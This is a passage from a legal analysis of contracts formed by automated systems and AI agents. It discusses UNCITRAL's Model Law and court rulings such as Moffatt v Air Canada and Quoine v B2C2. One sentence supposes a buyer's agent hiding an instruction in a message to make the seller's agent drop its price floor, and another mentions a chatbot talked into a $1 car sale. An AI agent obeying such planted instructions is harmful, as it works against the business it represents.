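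Condition (b) looks harder to meet because nobody at the buyer's company saw the price, but it does not require actual knowledge. It is enough that a reasonable person in the buyer's position would have known that the seller did not expect to sell at $4, and a company ordering a thousand chairs knows roughly what chairs cost. It is somewhat unclear how this standard applies when the buyer has left everything to software. The drafters considered a rule on whether a person's state of mind could be inferred from the design of a system and the circumstances in which they put it into operation, but they left the question to judges. That uncertainty should not matter much here, since the price would have looked wrong to almost anyone. Both conditions hold, so the buyer cannot insist on its chairs at $4.

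Condition (a) is debatable in the $34 deal. The seller's floor was $38, so it did not expect a sale at $34. It is less clear whether the seller could reasonably have expected one, since the phone-shopping study found that agents do overstep their limits, and $34 is close to $38.

A court need not resolve this, because condition (b) is not met. The buyer did not know about the $38 floor and could not have inferred it from an ordinary price. The seller must therefore deliver the chairs or pay damages.

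The different results make practical sense because only the seller could have enforced the $38 floor, while the buyer could have spotted the $4 mistake with a simple price check. Article 8 leaves the loss with the seller unless the buyer had good reason to notice the error.

The second result could change if the facts were slightly different. If the seller's agent mentions its $38 floor during the negotiation and then agrees to $34 anyway, the buyer's messages are evidence that the seller did not want this price, although the buyer could say that sellers often abandon a supposed final offer. The result could also change if the buyer's agent hides an instruction in a message that causes the seller's agent to ignore its floor. The Guide mentions outside interference as one cause of unexpected output, and a buyer that planned the trick can hardly deny knowing that the seller did not expect the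 output. The seller would still have to satisfy condition (a).

Article 8 differs from the older rules on errors in more than its subject:

| | Uniform Act, section 10 (errors by individuals) | UN convention, article 14 | Model Law, article 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what went wrong | A person dealing with another party's software | A person dealing with another party's software | A party's own software |
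| Main condition | The software gave no chance to prevent or correct the error | The software gave no chance to correct the error | The action was not reasonably to be expected, and the other side knew or ought to have known this |
| Duties afterwards | Prompt notice, return of the goods, no benefit from them | Notice as soon as possible, no material benefit from the goods | None stated |
| Parties can agree otherwise | No | Yes | Yes |

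The last row could matter a lot in practice. A marketplace could make every order final in its rules, and a small seller would have to give up the protection of article 8 to trade there. A marketplace could instead adopt rules that let it cancel obviously mistaken orders more quickly than a court could.

### Automation as an excuse for breach

The $4 and $34 deals are about escaping a contract that software made. Article 10 deals with breaking one, as happened in the resold deal. Under that article, unless the law provides otherwise, a party cannot escape the consequences of breaking a legal rule solely because it used an automated system.

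The drafters first considered requiring whoever operates a system to make sure that the system complies with the law. Because the operator may be a third party, they instead barred the contracting parties from using automation as an excuse. A promise in a contract is not strictly a "rule of law" in the sense of the Model Law, so the Guide states that article 10 is intended to cover failure to perform a binding contract. The seller of the resold chairs could not defend itself by blaming the software.

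However, Article 10 might not settle the German dispute over careful sellers. A seller that had tested and monitored its AI agent would argue that it was not at fault, a defence German law gives to everyone, rather than that it used an automated system. The word "solely" leaves room for that argument. The stronger reply is still the German law argument that software should count as a helper for whose failures the seller is responsible.

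Articles 8 and 10 are also in some tension. In the Guide, UNCITRAL suggests that article 8 could defeat a claim for breach when the alleged breach is an unexpected message to a connected device. The seller of the resold chairs might therefore argue that it never expected its agent to sell them twice and that the first buyer must have realised this.

This argument should fail because the first buyer is not relying on the second sale. It is complaining that 1,000 chairs did not arrive, and it would have the same complaint if they had been lost in the warehouse. The argument for applying Article 8 would be stronger if the seller's software had mistakenly emailed the buyer to cancel the order, an hour after a manager confirmed that the chairs were on their way. A buyer that ignored the obvious contradiction, bought replacements at $55 and sued for the difference would be relying on the message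 itself.

### Enactment so far

No state appears to have enacted the Model Law. UNCITRAL's overview, updated on 1 September 2026, covers eleven model laws but not this one. The six enactments that UNCITRAL (2026) lists for 2025 all concern older texts, on electronic commerce, electronic transferable records and cross-border insolvency. This evidence is not conclusive, because the General Assembly only invited states to report their use of the Model Law, and a legislature could borrow an article without reporting it.

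The rules may also spread through the Commonwealth, which adopted a Model Law on Digital Trade for its 56 member countries in September 2025. Atkinson (2026) explains that this law combines UNCITRAL's texts on electronic commerce into one. Its provisions on automated contracts follow the 2024 Model Law, and others cover attribution and a person's input errors. Atkinson mentions no equivalent of article 8. St Kitts and Nevis was the first member to begin adopting the law, opening a consultation in November 2025.

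For now, the Model Law is useful in a dispute mainly as support for a legal argument. A lawyer could cite the Guide to show what an international group of experts considered reasonable, but a judge in New York or Berlin would be free to ignore it.

### Consumer assistants in Europe

The Model Law yields to consumer protection law, and European consumer law may soon have its own rules for AI agents. The European Law Institute's model rules on digital assistants start from a position similar to the Model Law's, treating what a consumer's assistant does as the consumer's own act. A shop can therefore treat the assistant's order like any other, and the consumer keeps the protection of consumer law. The Institute also addresses how much control the consumer has over the assistant and whether its supplier has a conflict of interest.

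The European Commission's proposal for a Digital Fairness Act, presented on 11 November 2026, would put some of the same ideas into binding law. The European Parliament and the Council must still agree to it, and its rules would apply 12 months after it enters into force. According to Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), article 26 would require businesses that offer such software to let consumers choose, on first use, whether to confirm every contract, only those that meet criteria they set, such as a price limit, or none. Consumers could change their choice at any time. Article 26 would not cover financial services.

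The choice would not be available when the provider has a financial interest in the purchase. If the provider receives any payment for proposing a contract, or has another conflict of interest with the seller, the software must disclose this and ask the consumer to confirm. In Riedl and Desai's example of the $450 purchase, the user would learn of the provider's arrangement with the seller before buying. The user might still never hear about the cheaper offer, but would have a reason to look for it.

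A breach of these duties would count as an unfair commercial practice. The current directive on such practices requires that consumers harmed by them have access to compensation and, where appropriate, a price reduction or an end to the contract. The proposal carries over the directive's substance, so a user whose assistant concealed a commission may have a similar claim. That claim is better suited to the provider than to the seller, who may have done nothing wrong.

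Existing law often gives consumers a simpler way to undo a purchase. A person in the EU who buys goods online can generally withdraw within 14 days without giving a reason, and the recitals to the proposal confirm that using an AI agent does not waive consumer rights. Someone whose assistant orders 40 dining chairs instead of four can usually return them without proving a mistake or showing what the seller knew. Fresh food is a common exception, and companies do not have this right.

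### What the statutes leave to contract law

Under all these texts, the seller in the resold deal has broken a valid contract. None of them determines whether the buyer should receive $15,000 for the difference between the contract and market prices, the return of its $5,000 deposit, or the chairs. The uniform Act leaves those questions to ordinary sales law, and article 7 of the Model Law likewise separates attribution from its legal consequences.

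The Model Law recognises that software can carry out a remedy. Under it, performance includes ending a contract and using remedies the parties have agreed on, and a court may not disregard such a step solely because no person reviewed it. The buyer's agent could therefore cancel the order and request the deposit back within seconds of the delivery date passing, provided the contract or the general law gives a right to do so.

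Article 8 also provides only a partial remedy, because it prevents the buyer in the $4 deal from relying on the offer but has no rules on what happens next. Suppose the seller's warehouse shipped the chairs before anyone noticed the price, and the buyer's staff have been using them for a month. Section 10 of the American Act would require an individual who wanted to undo an order to give prompt notice and return the goods. Article 8 has no rules on when the seller must object, who pays for transport and a month's wear, or whether the buyer may keep the chairs if it offers the market price. A court would have to answer these questions with the national law of mistake and restitution, as it would if an employee had typed the $4 by mistake.

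## Court rulings on wrong prices and promises made by software

Judges were deciding disputes over computer-made contracts long before UNCITRAL drafted its Model Law, using general legal doctrines such as waiver, mistake and negligence. In most of the cases, a company's software gave a customer a price or a promise that the company did not want to honour.

### An insurance policy that a computer reinstated

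Alfred Bockhorst, a driver in Kansas, let his State Farm car insurance lapse in August 1969 by not paying the premium. At about 12:45 a.m. on October 4, he had an accident that killed a pedestrian. Later that morning he posted a cheque for six months' premium to State Farm's local agent and told the agent about the accident.

The agent forwarded the cheque to the regional office without mentioning the accident. State Farm's claims staff knew about the accident by October 6, but another division entered the payment into a computer, which reinstated the policy from 12:01 a.m. on October 4, 44 minutes before the accident. State Farm posted the notice on October 10. It waited until November 18 to tell Bockhorst that the policy did not cover the accident, and later refunded his premium.

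In *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Company v. Alfred E. Bockhorst et al* (1972), State Farm asked for a declaration that it owed nothing. The US Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit ruled for Bockhorst under Kansas law, holding that the company had waived its right to refuse cover for a loss that had already happened. Waiver occurs when a party that knows all the facts intentionally gives up a right. State Farm argued that it had given up nothing intentionally, because the division handling the renewal heard of the accident only after the payment was in the computer. The judges disagreed, writing, "If the computer does not think like a man, it is man's fault." They held that the company knew whatever its claims staff knew, and that its employees could have supplied the missing facts.

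The court did not set an amount because the parties disputed only whether the policy applied, but a claim of more than $10,000 depended on the answer. Bockhorst got the coverage that the notice promised. The refund would have been enough only if there had been no contract.

The remark about man's fault assumes that a computer does only what people tell it to do, so it applies poorly to AI agents. The reasoning about knowledge applies better. A furniture seller whose staff notice the $4 order and say nothing for five weeks would be in much the same position as State Farm, even if nobody could explain why the AI agent had offered that price.

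### Printers for $66

Digilandmall, a Singapore company, sold a Hewlett Packard laser printer online for 3,854 Singapore dollars. On January 8, 2003, an employee of a related company accidentally changed the price to $66 while working on a training template. Digilandmall's staff learned of the error five days later, when a customer asked about it. By then 784 people had ordered 4,086 printers, and the company's system had automatically confirmed the orders. Six friends had ordered 1,606 of them, according to the Singapore High Court (2004), and they sued when Digilandmall refused to deliver. At the list price, their printers were worth about $6.1 million more than they had agreed to pay.

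In *Chwee Kin Keong and Others v Digilandmall.com Pte Ltd* (2005), the Singapore Court of Appeal accepted that each automatic confirmation had, on its face, concluded a contract. Normally a seller must honour a mistaken offer, but the contract is void for unilateral mistake if the buyer knew of the error.

The Court of Appeal required proof that the buyers actually knew of the error, whereas the trial judge had thought it enough that they ought to have known. However, the Court of Appeal made actual knowledge fairly easy to prove. A judge may infer it from the circumstances, including what a reasonable person would have realised, and buyers who deliberately ignore the obvious are treated as knowing. One of the six heard from a friend in an online chat that the price was probably wrong, and replied that he wanted as many printers as he could get. Others looked up the usual price, about US$2,000,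 then ordered before dawn. The judges had a slight doubt about one buyer, who telephoned later that day to confirm his purchase, but were sure he had at least suspected a mistake.

They also kept a fallback for cases in which the buyer did not know of the error but should have. Under equity, a body of rules that judges developed to soften the common law, a court may set the contract aside if the buyer also behaved improperly, for instance by suspecting an error and deliberately not mentioning it. Carelessness is not enough, because the parties to a contract owe each other no duty of care.

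The two routes can affect outsiders differently. Suppose the buyer in the $4 deal has already resold the chairs to a hotel that knew nothing of the mistake. If the first sale is void, the hotel has no right to the chairs. If a court instead sets the sale aside in equity, it can protect the hotel and adjust the rights of the buyer and seller between themselves.

The six friends received no printers and no damages. They had to pay 90% of Digilandmall's appeal costs but only two-thirds of its trial costs, because the company had lost on its other defences. Digilandmall could rely on the mistake despite its carelessness. The judgment covers only those six buyers. The other 778 customers had ordered an average of about three printers each, and someone who bought one printer believing $66 was a clearance price would have had a much better case.

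Software on the buyer's side makes the rule harder to apply. In the $4 deal, a purchasing manager who saw the price and ordered anyway would lose the chairs. If only the buyer's AI agent saw it, nobody had actual knowledge. The equitable fallback does not obviously help the seller either, because the Singapore Court of Appeal has said that improper conduct must rest on what the buyer actually knew. The seller would be better off under article 8 of the Model Law, which also protects it when the buyer ought to have known. One of the six friends had left his ordering entirely to his brother, and the judges attributed the brother's knowledge to him because the brother was his agent. Whether software can know things on its user's behalf was an issue in a later Singapore case, *Quoine v B2C2*.

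### Air Canada's chatbot

On the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The airline offers reduced fares to people who travel because of a death in the family. Its chatbot told Moffatt that passengers could apply for the reduced fare after travelling, within 90 days of buying the ticket. But Air Canada did not accept applications after travel, and the chatbot had linked to a page that made this clear. Moffatt paid full fare both ways and applied for a refund. The airline admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but did not give the refund.

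In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Christopher Rivers of the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, found largely for Moffatt. Moffatt had no lawyer and had not named a legal ground. Rivers treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation, a tort (a wrong that does not depend on breach of a contract). The customer must show that the company owed a duty of care and carelessly made a false or misleading statement, and that the customer suffered a loss by reasonably relying on it.

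Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". Rivers considered the chatbot part of the website. Gilbert + Tobin attributes the phrase about a separate entity to the airline, but it is Rivers's paraphrase.

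The airline also defended itself badly, providing no information about how the chatbot worked and relying on contract terms it did not produce. Rivers therefore found it careless without any evidence of how it had tested the software, because it had not explained why customers should check one part of its website against another. An airline with better records and a prominent warning might do better. Legal scholar Steve Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, calls the case "a low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, views it more favorably, as an incremental step from older rulings on pre-programmed tools.

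Rivers awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees. The damages should have been $670.88, because the calculation contains two $10 errors. Moffatt's tickets cost $1,640.36, not $1,630.36, and the outbound flight at the reduced fare would have cost $464.23, not $474.23.

### What a misrepresentation claim is worth

Unlike expectation damages, damages for misrepresentation put customers where they would have been if nobody had made the false statement. Rivers applied this measure and did not decide whether the chatbot had made a binding promise.

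In Moffatt's case, the two measures happen to give the same sum. The usual formula for misrepresentation, which Rivers cited, is the price paid less the market value of what the customer received. Applied literally, it might have given Moffatt nothing, since a last-minute seat was presumably worth the ordinary fare. Rivers instead treated the reduced fare of $380 as the market value, so Moffatt received the same amount as if the promise had been kept. This is defensible, because a customer who knew the correct rule could have applied for the reduced fare before flying. However, Rivers also found that Moffatt would not have flown at short notice at the full fare. That finding points to a different calculation, the full price of the tickets less the trip's value to Moffatt.

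The measures usually differ more. Suppose the furniture seller's AI agent tells the buyer that the 1,000 chairs are solid oak. Oak chairs would be worth $55 each, but the seller delivers beech chairs worth $38 each.

| Price the buyer paid | Damages for breach, if "solid oak" was a term of the contract | Damages for negligent misrepresentation |
|---|---|---|
| $40 a chair | $17,000 ($55 − $38) | $2,000 ($40 − $38) |
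| $60 a chair | $17,000 ($55 − $38) | $22,000 ($60 − $38) |

A buyer who made a good bargain is therefore better off suing for breach, which preserves the bargain, while one who overpaid is better off claiming misrepresentation. Misrepresentation can also lead to rescission, even when the person who made the statement was blameless, as the Singapore judges noted in the printer case. The buyer who paid $60 a chair could then return the chairs and recover the full $60,000.

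A buyer who claims negligent misrepresentation must prove both carelessness and a false statement. There may have been no false statement in the resold deal, because the seller meant to deliver the 1,000 chairs when its AI agent promised them at $40. A broken promise is not normally a misrepresentation, so the buyer needs a contract to recover its $15,000. This would be different if the AI agent had said the chairs were in stock when it had already sold them.

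The tort is most useful to a customer who has no contract to enforce. The customer of the forecasting software would be in that position if a court applied agency law, but could still argue that the seller had carelessly let its software send false statements, and claim any money it wasted by relying on them.

English law might treat such claims somewhat differently. Young (2026) explains in *When chatbots mislead* that an actionable misrepresentation is a false statement by a party or its agent that induces the other side to make a contract, and that autonomous software fits poorly with a doctrine built on human intention and agency. According to Enyo Law's *Liability in the age of AI*, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce concluded in July 2026 that liability for a negligent misstatement may arise if the AI's output is attributable to a legal person. The taskforce is an expert group that publishes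 non-binding statements of English law.

### A chatbot's promise of 100,000 yuan

In June 2025 a general-purpose chatbot gave a user in China false information about a university campus. The user objected, but the chatbot insisted that it was right and promised 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if it was wrong. When the user showed it the university's admissions information, the chatbot admitted the error and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court. The user sued the developer there for 9,999 yuan.

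The court dismissed the claim, and neither side appealed. It announced the outcome on December 29, 2025, though Ivy Liang of the law firm Gowling WLG dates the ruling to January 2026. The judgment was not public when CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026) appeared in February, so commentators have had to rely on summaries. The fullest summary is *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026), in the Chinese legal newspaper 浙江法治报.

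According to that report, the court gave four reasons why the promise did not bind the developer:

1. AI has no legal personality, so it cannot make a declaration of intent or act as somebody's messenger, agent or representative.
2. The developer had not used the model as a tool to set or communicate its own intentions.
3. Social expectations and business practice did not justify relying on a randomly generated promise.
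4. The developer had never indicated that it was willing to be bound by what the AI generated.

The user also claimed in tort for missing a chance to apply to the university and for the cost of checking the information. The court required proof of fault instead of applying the strict liability used for defective products, partly because developers have limited control over what a model generates and partly to avoid holding back the industry. It found that the developer had taken reasonable care by displaying warnings on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat, and by having the model look up documents before answering, a common way to improve accuracy. The user had also failed to prove any loss, or that the false information had affected a decision.

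This result differs from Moffatt's mostly because the facts were different. Air Canada had put its chatbot on its website to answer questions about its fares. The developer in Hangzhou offered an app for writing and looking things up, and had not asked it to settle complaints. Moffatt bought two tickets because of what the chatbot said, whereas the user in Hangzhou apparently did nothing in reliance on the promise except sue. Negligent misrepresentation requires a loss, which Moffatt had and the user in Hangzhou apparently did not, so the Hangzhou claim would probably have failed in British Columbia too.

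Taken alone, the court's first reason conflicts with the Canadian approach, because it would mean that no company is bound by anything its sales software agrees to. But the court also asked whether the developer had used the model as a tool to express its intentions, which would have been pointless if the first reason were sufficient. Unlike the developer, a furniture seller that puts an AI agent in charge of selling chairs has used it as such a tool. The seller would still have a good argument against being bound if the agent promised the buyer $100,000 for late delivery of a $40,000 order, since few buyers would take that promise seriously.

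The two decisions differ more clearly on care. The Hangzhou court compared the developer's precautions with those of the industry, while Rivers looked mainly at whether the customer had received a wrong answer. If Air Canada had displayed conspicuous warnings and used the standard techniques, it might well have won under the Hangzhou test. Rivers would probably still have asked why an airline offers a source of information that its customers should not trust.

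### The beauty doctors' website

A German ruling of May 2026 is closer to Moffatt's case on whether a chatbot's answer counts as the company's own statement. The chatbot of Aesthetify, a company offering beauty treatments, told a website visitor that the company's two managing directors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. Both were doctors, but neither had the specialist qualification. A consumer association sued under unfair competition law, and the Higher Regional Court of Hamm upheld the claim in full.

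Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, that an outside firm had built it, and that the firm had trained it only on accurate material from Aesthetify's website. But the judges held that the answers were Aesthetify's own commercial conduct. They relied on a 2021 decision in which Germany's Federal Court of Justice had attributed contracts drafted by an online document generator to the company behind it. Like the chatbot, the generator produced each text without human involvement, although it assembled passages that people had written. The judges also said that Aesthetify had control over the chatbot, because after the complaint it had easily stopped the false answers with a new instruction and a keyword filter.

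That last argument could apply to almost any company, since almost any company can change its AI agent's instructions after something goes wrong and so has control in this sense. But that control doesn't mean the company could have foreseen the error, and a German court would have to consider foreseeability if the company defended a damages claim by denying fault.

The court issued an injunction, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each culpable violation, and awarded the association €260 for the cost of its warning letter. Nobody had to prove a loss, and the ruling awarded patients no money. According to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), the ruling was not yet final in June because the judges had allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. MME (2026), a Swiss law firm, notes that the reasoning settles responsibility only within unfair competition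 law.

A 2025 California law, AB 316, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves by saying that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026). They can still dispute causation, foreseeability and their share of the fault.

### Deals made by AI agents

No court appears to have ruled in 2025 or 2026 on a contract that an AI agent negotiated or broke. *Amazon v. Perplexity* concerned access to a website. In June 2026 DLA Piper knew of no American ruling comparable to Moffatt's case or the one in Hamm. 4 Pump Court's *The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) noted in July 2026 that few cases on AI liability had reached the courts.

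Some reported disputes have not led to a judgment. Gilbert + Tobin describe a man who persuaded the chatbot of a General Motors dealer to accept $1 for a new car. The printer case suggests that the dealer would not be bound, since a customer who talks a chatbot into an absurd price knows that the dealer does not mean it. A harder example appeared on a British legal advice forum in February 2026, after a chat assistant offered a customer 80% off and the customer ordered more than £8,000 of goods. *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, a post on the website of a Syracuse University law journal, uses the incident to argue that courts should hold businesses to what their chatbots say, through apparent authority. But shops do sometimes sell stock at 80% off, so a court would want to know how the customer obtained the offer and whether they believed it was genuine.

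The decided cases give limited help with such disputes. Only the Singapore ruling comes from a country's highest court. The Tenth Circuit found no Kansas case on the exact point it decided under Kansas law, the British Columbia tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts, and the rulings in Hamm and Hangzhou are first-instance decisions. The sample is also skewed, because a company that expects to lose a dispute over a few hundred dollars will usually pay. The disputes that reach judgment tend to involve someone unusually unwilling to settle or, in the printer case, someone seeking an unusually large gain.

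Still, over more than fifty years, courts and tribunals in three countries refused to let companies blame their computers for errors in tasks the companies had given them, so the furniture seller probably couldn't escape liability by blaming its AI agent. The cases give much less guidance on what the seller would have to pay. The customers were all people complaining about what a company's software had told them, not about goods it had sold to somebody else. None of the judges had to calculate expectation damages for a promise that software made and then broke.

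## The Quoine v B2C2 dispute between trading algorithms

The Singapore courts came close to making that calculation in a dispute over cryptocurrency trades between two computer programs late one night in April 2017. Quoine, which ran an exchange in Singapore, cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2, the English trading firm that had profited from them, sued. The facts come from the Singapore International Commercial Court's trial judgment, *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (2019), and the Singapore Court of Appeal's judgment, *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), in which four of the five judges upheld B2C2's contract claim.

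Both programs followed fixed rules, so neither was an AI agent. But the appeal judges knew of no earlier case in which a party had relied on unilateral mistake after algorithms made the contract, so their ruling is an obvious starting point for arguments about AI agents.

### The night of 19 April 2017

Quoine was also the main market maker on its own exchange, constantly offering to buy and sell so that customers could always trade. It did this with a program that copied prices from other exchanges. On 13 April Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update this program, which lost its price data and stopped offering to trade Ether for Bitcoin. Nobody noticed, because the program's error messages were turned off. The remaining orders ran out over the next six days.

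Two customers, the firm Pulsar and the trader Yu Tomita, had borrowed Ether from Quoine. The exchange monitored such loans by calculating the cost of buying the Ether back at the prices then on offer. With few orders left, that cost rose sharply, and the exchange's software treated both borrowers as unable to repay. It automatically bought Ether for them at the best available price. The first purchases for Pulsar, at 11.31 p.m., cost about 0.04 Bitcoin per Ether, the normal rate. The price then climbed to 1 Bitcoin as the cheaper offers ran out. At 11.52 p.m. B2C2's program offered Ether at about 10 Bitcoin, and the exchange's software accepted.

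B2C2 sold about 309 Ether for more than 3,000 Bitcoin, when at the normal rate it would have received about 12. Pulsar had only 13.5 Bitcoin in its account, but Quoine's software did not check balances, so it credited B2C2 with Bitcoin that Pulsar did not have. Quoine's chief technology officer, Mario Gomez Lozada, admitted at trial that this was poor design.

At 6.15 the next morning B2C2's director, Maxime Boonen, emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown" and asked for an urgent call. Lozada cancelled the trades that day, with Pulsar's strong encouragement.

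### B2C2's fallback price

B2C2's program normally set its prices by looking at the 20 best orders on the exchange and ignoring very small ones. If there were no usable orders, the calculation would fail and the program would stop. Boonen, who had written nearly all of it, wanted it to run day and night without supervision, so he built in two fallback prices, which the judges call "deep prices", of 10 Bitcoin for selling one Ether and 0.00001 Bitcoin for buying one.

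Boonen's first fallback price for selling was close to infinity. He later used 50 Bitcoin, then settled on 10 in June 2016. Quoine's expert suspected that he had lowered it so that exchanges would be less likely to reject the order, and Boonen agreed that this was one reason. He also said that 50 was too high to protect usefully against faults, and that he no longer wanted a single number for every currency B2C2 traded. The price had to be good enough that B2C2 "would not regret it" if someone accepted.

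The expert also showed that the safeguards were one-sided. The program did not send its fallback offer to buy, because the order fell below a $20 minimum. It limited how much Ether B2C2 could sell, but not how much Bitcoin B2C2 could receive in return. Even so, the trial judge, Simon Thorley, found Boonen's programming opportunistic but "in no respect sinister". Boonen knew that someone might accept the fallback price, thought it unlikely, and did not consider in any detail how it might happen.

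The fallback price was the main human choice behind B2C2's side of the trades, so Boonen's reason for choosing it mattered. If he had chosen it to profit from other people's errors, B2C2 would have been much like the friends who ordered $66 printers before dawn in the Digilandmall case. But if he had chosen it to keep his program running, B2C2 had only made an expensive offer that someone accepted.

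### Quoine's breach

B2C2 claimed that Quoine had breached its terms of use by reversing 13 filled orders (Thorley counted seven). Under those terms, once the exchange had filled an order, "such an action is irreversible". Quoine pointed to a risk statement on its website that mentioned cancelling trades at an "aberrant value". Both courts held that the statement was not part of the contract, because Quoine had posted it without telling customers that their terms had changed. They also refused to imply a right to cancel, because it would have contradicted the word "irreversible".

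A person therefore decided to breach, as when the furniture seller refuses to ship after the $34 sale. Quoine had to argue that the trades were not binding because the borrowers had made a unilateral mistake. Quoine was not a party to those trades, which were between B2C2 and the borrowers, but the appeal judges assumed, without deciding, that it could rely on the borrowers' mistake.

### The programmer's knowledge

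In ordinary cases of unilateral mistake, a judge asks what the other side knew when it made the contract. On 19 April, nobody on either side knew about the trades until they were over. Quoine suggested that the court imagine the traders meeting on an exchange floor just before the trades, with the information then available. The majority rejected this as "wholly artificial". The traders had chosen to deal through programs, with no chance to review each trade, and had to accept the consequences.

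The majority asked instead what the programmer, Boonen, knew. B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning it always produced the same output from the same input. It could do only what Boonen had programmed it to do, so his knowledge was the closest thing to B2C2's knowledge of the trades. They considered what he knew from when he wrote the code until the programs made the contract, so someone who learns of a fault on the exchange and leaves a program running to profit from it cannot rely on having written the code innocently.

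Under the majority's test, a court asks whether the programmer knew, or ought to have known, that only a mistaken party would ever accept the offer, and whether the programmer was acting to take advantage of that mistake.

Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik had already objected to the trial judgment's focus on the programmer's knowledge. They thought it unrealistic to expect a programmer to know of a future mistake, and warned that anyone who traded by algorithm might escape the law of mistake altogether. Nik Yeo and Joseph Farmer also noted that the program was written before the mistake, but suggested that a programmer's state of mind could carry forward to a later mistake of the relevant kind. The majority similarly said that programmers need not have foreseen the particular mistake, as long as they foresaw, or should have foreseen, that type of mistake and designed the program to exploit it.

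B2C2 passed this test easily. To know of the borrowers' mistake in advance, Boonen would have had to foresee what the majority called "a perfect storm of events", and he had never thought about customers who traded with borrowed money. Quoine also pointed out that B2C2 had changed its own code on 13 April, the day of the password error. Thorley accepted that this was a routine change and that Boonen had not noticed the falling number of orders. The "database breakdown" email did not help Quoine because Boonen sent it after the trades. The majority thought it showed that the trades had surprised him and that he had not planned them.

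Quoine faced another obstacle because, at common law, a unilateral mistake must concern a term of the contract. The borrowers' orders were to buy at the best available price, and the software did that. Their mistake was to assume that the exchange would work properly. The majority said that the lack of a mistake about a term might be enough to defeat the common law defence, but still considered Boonen's knowledge because equity might cover other kinds of mistake. A lawyer could therefore argue that the rule about programmers was not necessary to the result, at least at common law. However, the judges developed the rule at length and in answer to their critics, so a lower court in Singapore would probably follow it.

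### Lord Mance's dissent

Jonathan Mance, a former judge of the UK Supreme Court, agreed with the majority on most points, including that the borrowers had made no mistake about a term. But he would have allowed Quoine to undo the trades in equity.

Mance asked whether any reasonable trader who knew the circumstances could have attributed the trades to anything but a fundamental error. He thought the answer was obviously no, since Boonen himself had called what happened a breakdown. B2C2 was connected to 15 exchanges, so Boonen could see almost at once that nothing extraordinary had happened in the wider market. Mance wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and he did not think that their users accept the results of obvious malfunctions.

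In his view, looking at what the programmer knew before the trades made the defence almost impossible to prove. Quoine would have had to show either that Boonen had predicted these trades or that every conceivable sale at 10 Bitcoin would be a mistake. Boonen could always reply that he had been preparing for some extreme event in the market. The trial judge's test ignored the fact that no such event had happened that night.

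Mance did not think Quoine's carelessness should decide the matter, because the same thing could have happened if a mouse had eaten through a cable. He preferred equity to the common law partly because equity lets a court protect third parties, such as an innocent buyer of B2C2's Bitcoin.

Mance also doubted whether Quoine had even apparent authority to make the sale for Pulsar, because most of the Bitcoin that Quoine's software sold did not exist. Nobody had argued this point. A user whose AI agent spends money the user does not have might be able to make the same argument.

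### Comparing the two tests

Changing a few facts shows how the tests differ.

| Facts | Majority | Mance |
|---|---|---|
| The trades as they happened | B2C2's trades stand | Quoine may undo them |
| Boonen learns on 15 April that a fault is emptying the exchange and leaves his program running to profit from it | B2C2 has the necessary knowledge, but Quoine must still show the right kind of mistake | Quoine may undo the trades |
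| Bitcoin really does collapse against Ether overnight, on every exchange | The trades stand | The trades stand |
| B2C2's program has already sold all the Bitcoin to strangers | The trades stand | A court may refuse to undo them, to protect the strangers |

On the facts, Mance's result seems fairer. B2C2 sold Ether worth about $16,000 for Bitcoin worth about $4 million, and recognised within hours that something had gone wrong. The majority's test also favours programmers who give less thought to how their programs might trade, since it helped B2C2 that Boonen had not considered how anyone might come to pay 10 Bitcoin for one Ether. Equity does not solve this problem, because it is difficult to find that someone acted unconscionably if they never considered the matter.

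The majority has a better argument about certainty. Market makers offset their trades on other exchanges almost immediately, and B2C2's program had sold nearly a third of the Bitcoin on nine of them before Quoine reversed the trades. The reversal left B2C2 without the Bitcoin that those sales were meant to offset. Mance could treat B2C2 as having suffered no harm only because nobody had argued that these sales were a reason to refuse relief. The majority's result also put the loss on Quoine, which had caused the problem and could have given itself a right to cancel. These arguments are persuasive for an exchange but weaker for two companies trading chairs, where one can phone the other the next morning before anything has left the warehouse.

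### Why B2C2 did not get the Bitcoin

B2C2 asked for specific performance, an order requiring Quoine to hand over the Bitcoin. Thorley refused because the price had risen so much that the order would cause Quoine substantial hardship. According to the Singapore International Commercial Court's summary, he did not think the difficulty of assessing damages outweighed that hardship.

Quoine had removed about 3,085 Bitcoin from B2C2's account. Bitcoin was worth about $1,300 when the programs made the trades and about $3,850 when Thorley gave judgment in March 2019, according to Cryptonewz (2019). Buying that many coins would have cost Quoine about $4 million at the earlier price and $11.9 million at the later one.

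B2C2 could fairly have argued that the extra $7.9 million was its loss, since it would have made that gain if it had kept the Bitcoin. But it could have bought Bitcoin elsewhere on 20 April 2017 and claimed the cost from Quoine, although it would have needed about $4 million of its own money. The refusal of specific performance was not among the issues on appeal.

Thorley's reasoning would not always protect a furniture seller. If the price of chairs tripled before the trial, a seller that had to buy 1,000 chairs on the open market could make the same argument as Quoine. A seller that still had the chairs in its warehouse would not have to buy any at the new price, though it would lose the chance to sell them for more.

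### How much Quoine owed

The parties had agreed to leave the amount of damages to a later hearing. In May 2019 B2C2 asked for both damages for breach of contract and compensation for breach of trust, and the Singapore International Commercial Court ruled that B2C2 could not recover both for the same loss. The judge postponed deciding whether B2C2 could choose between them.

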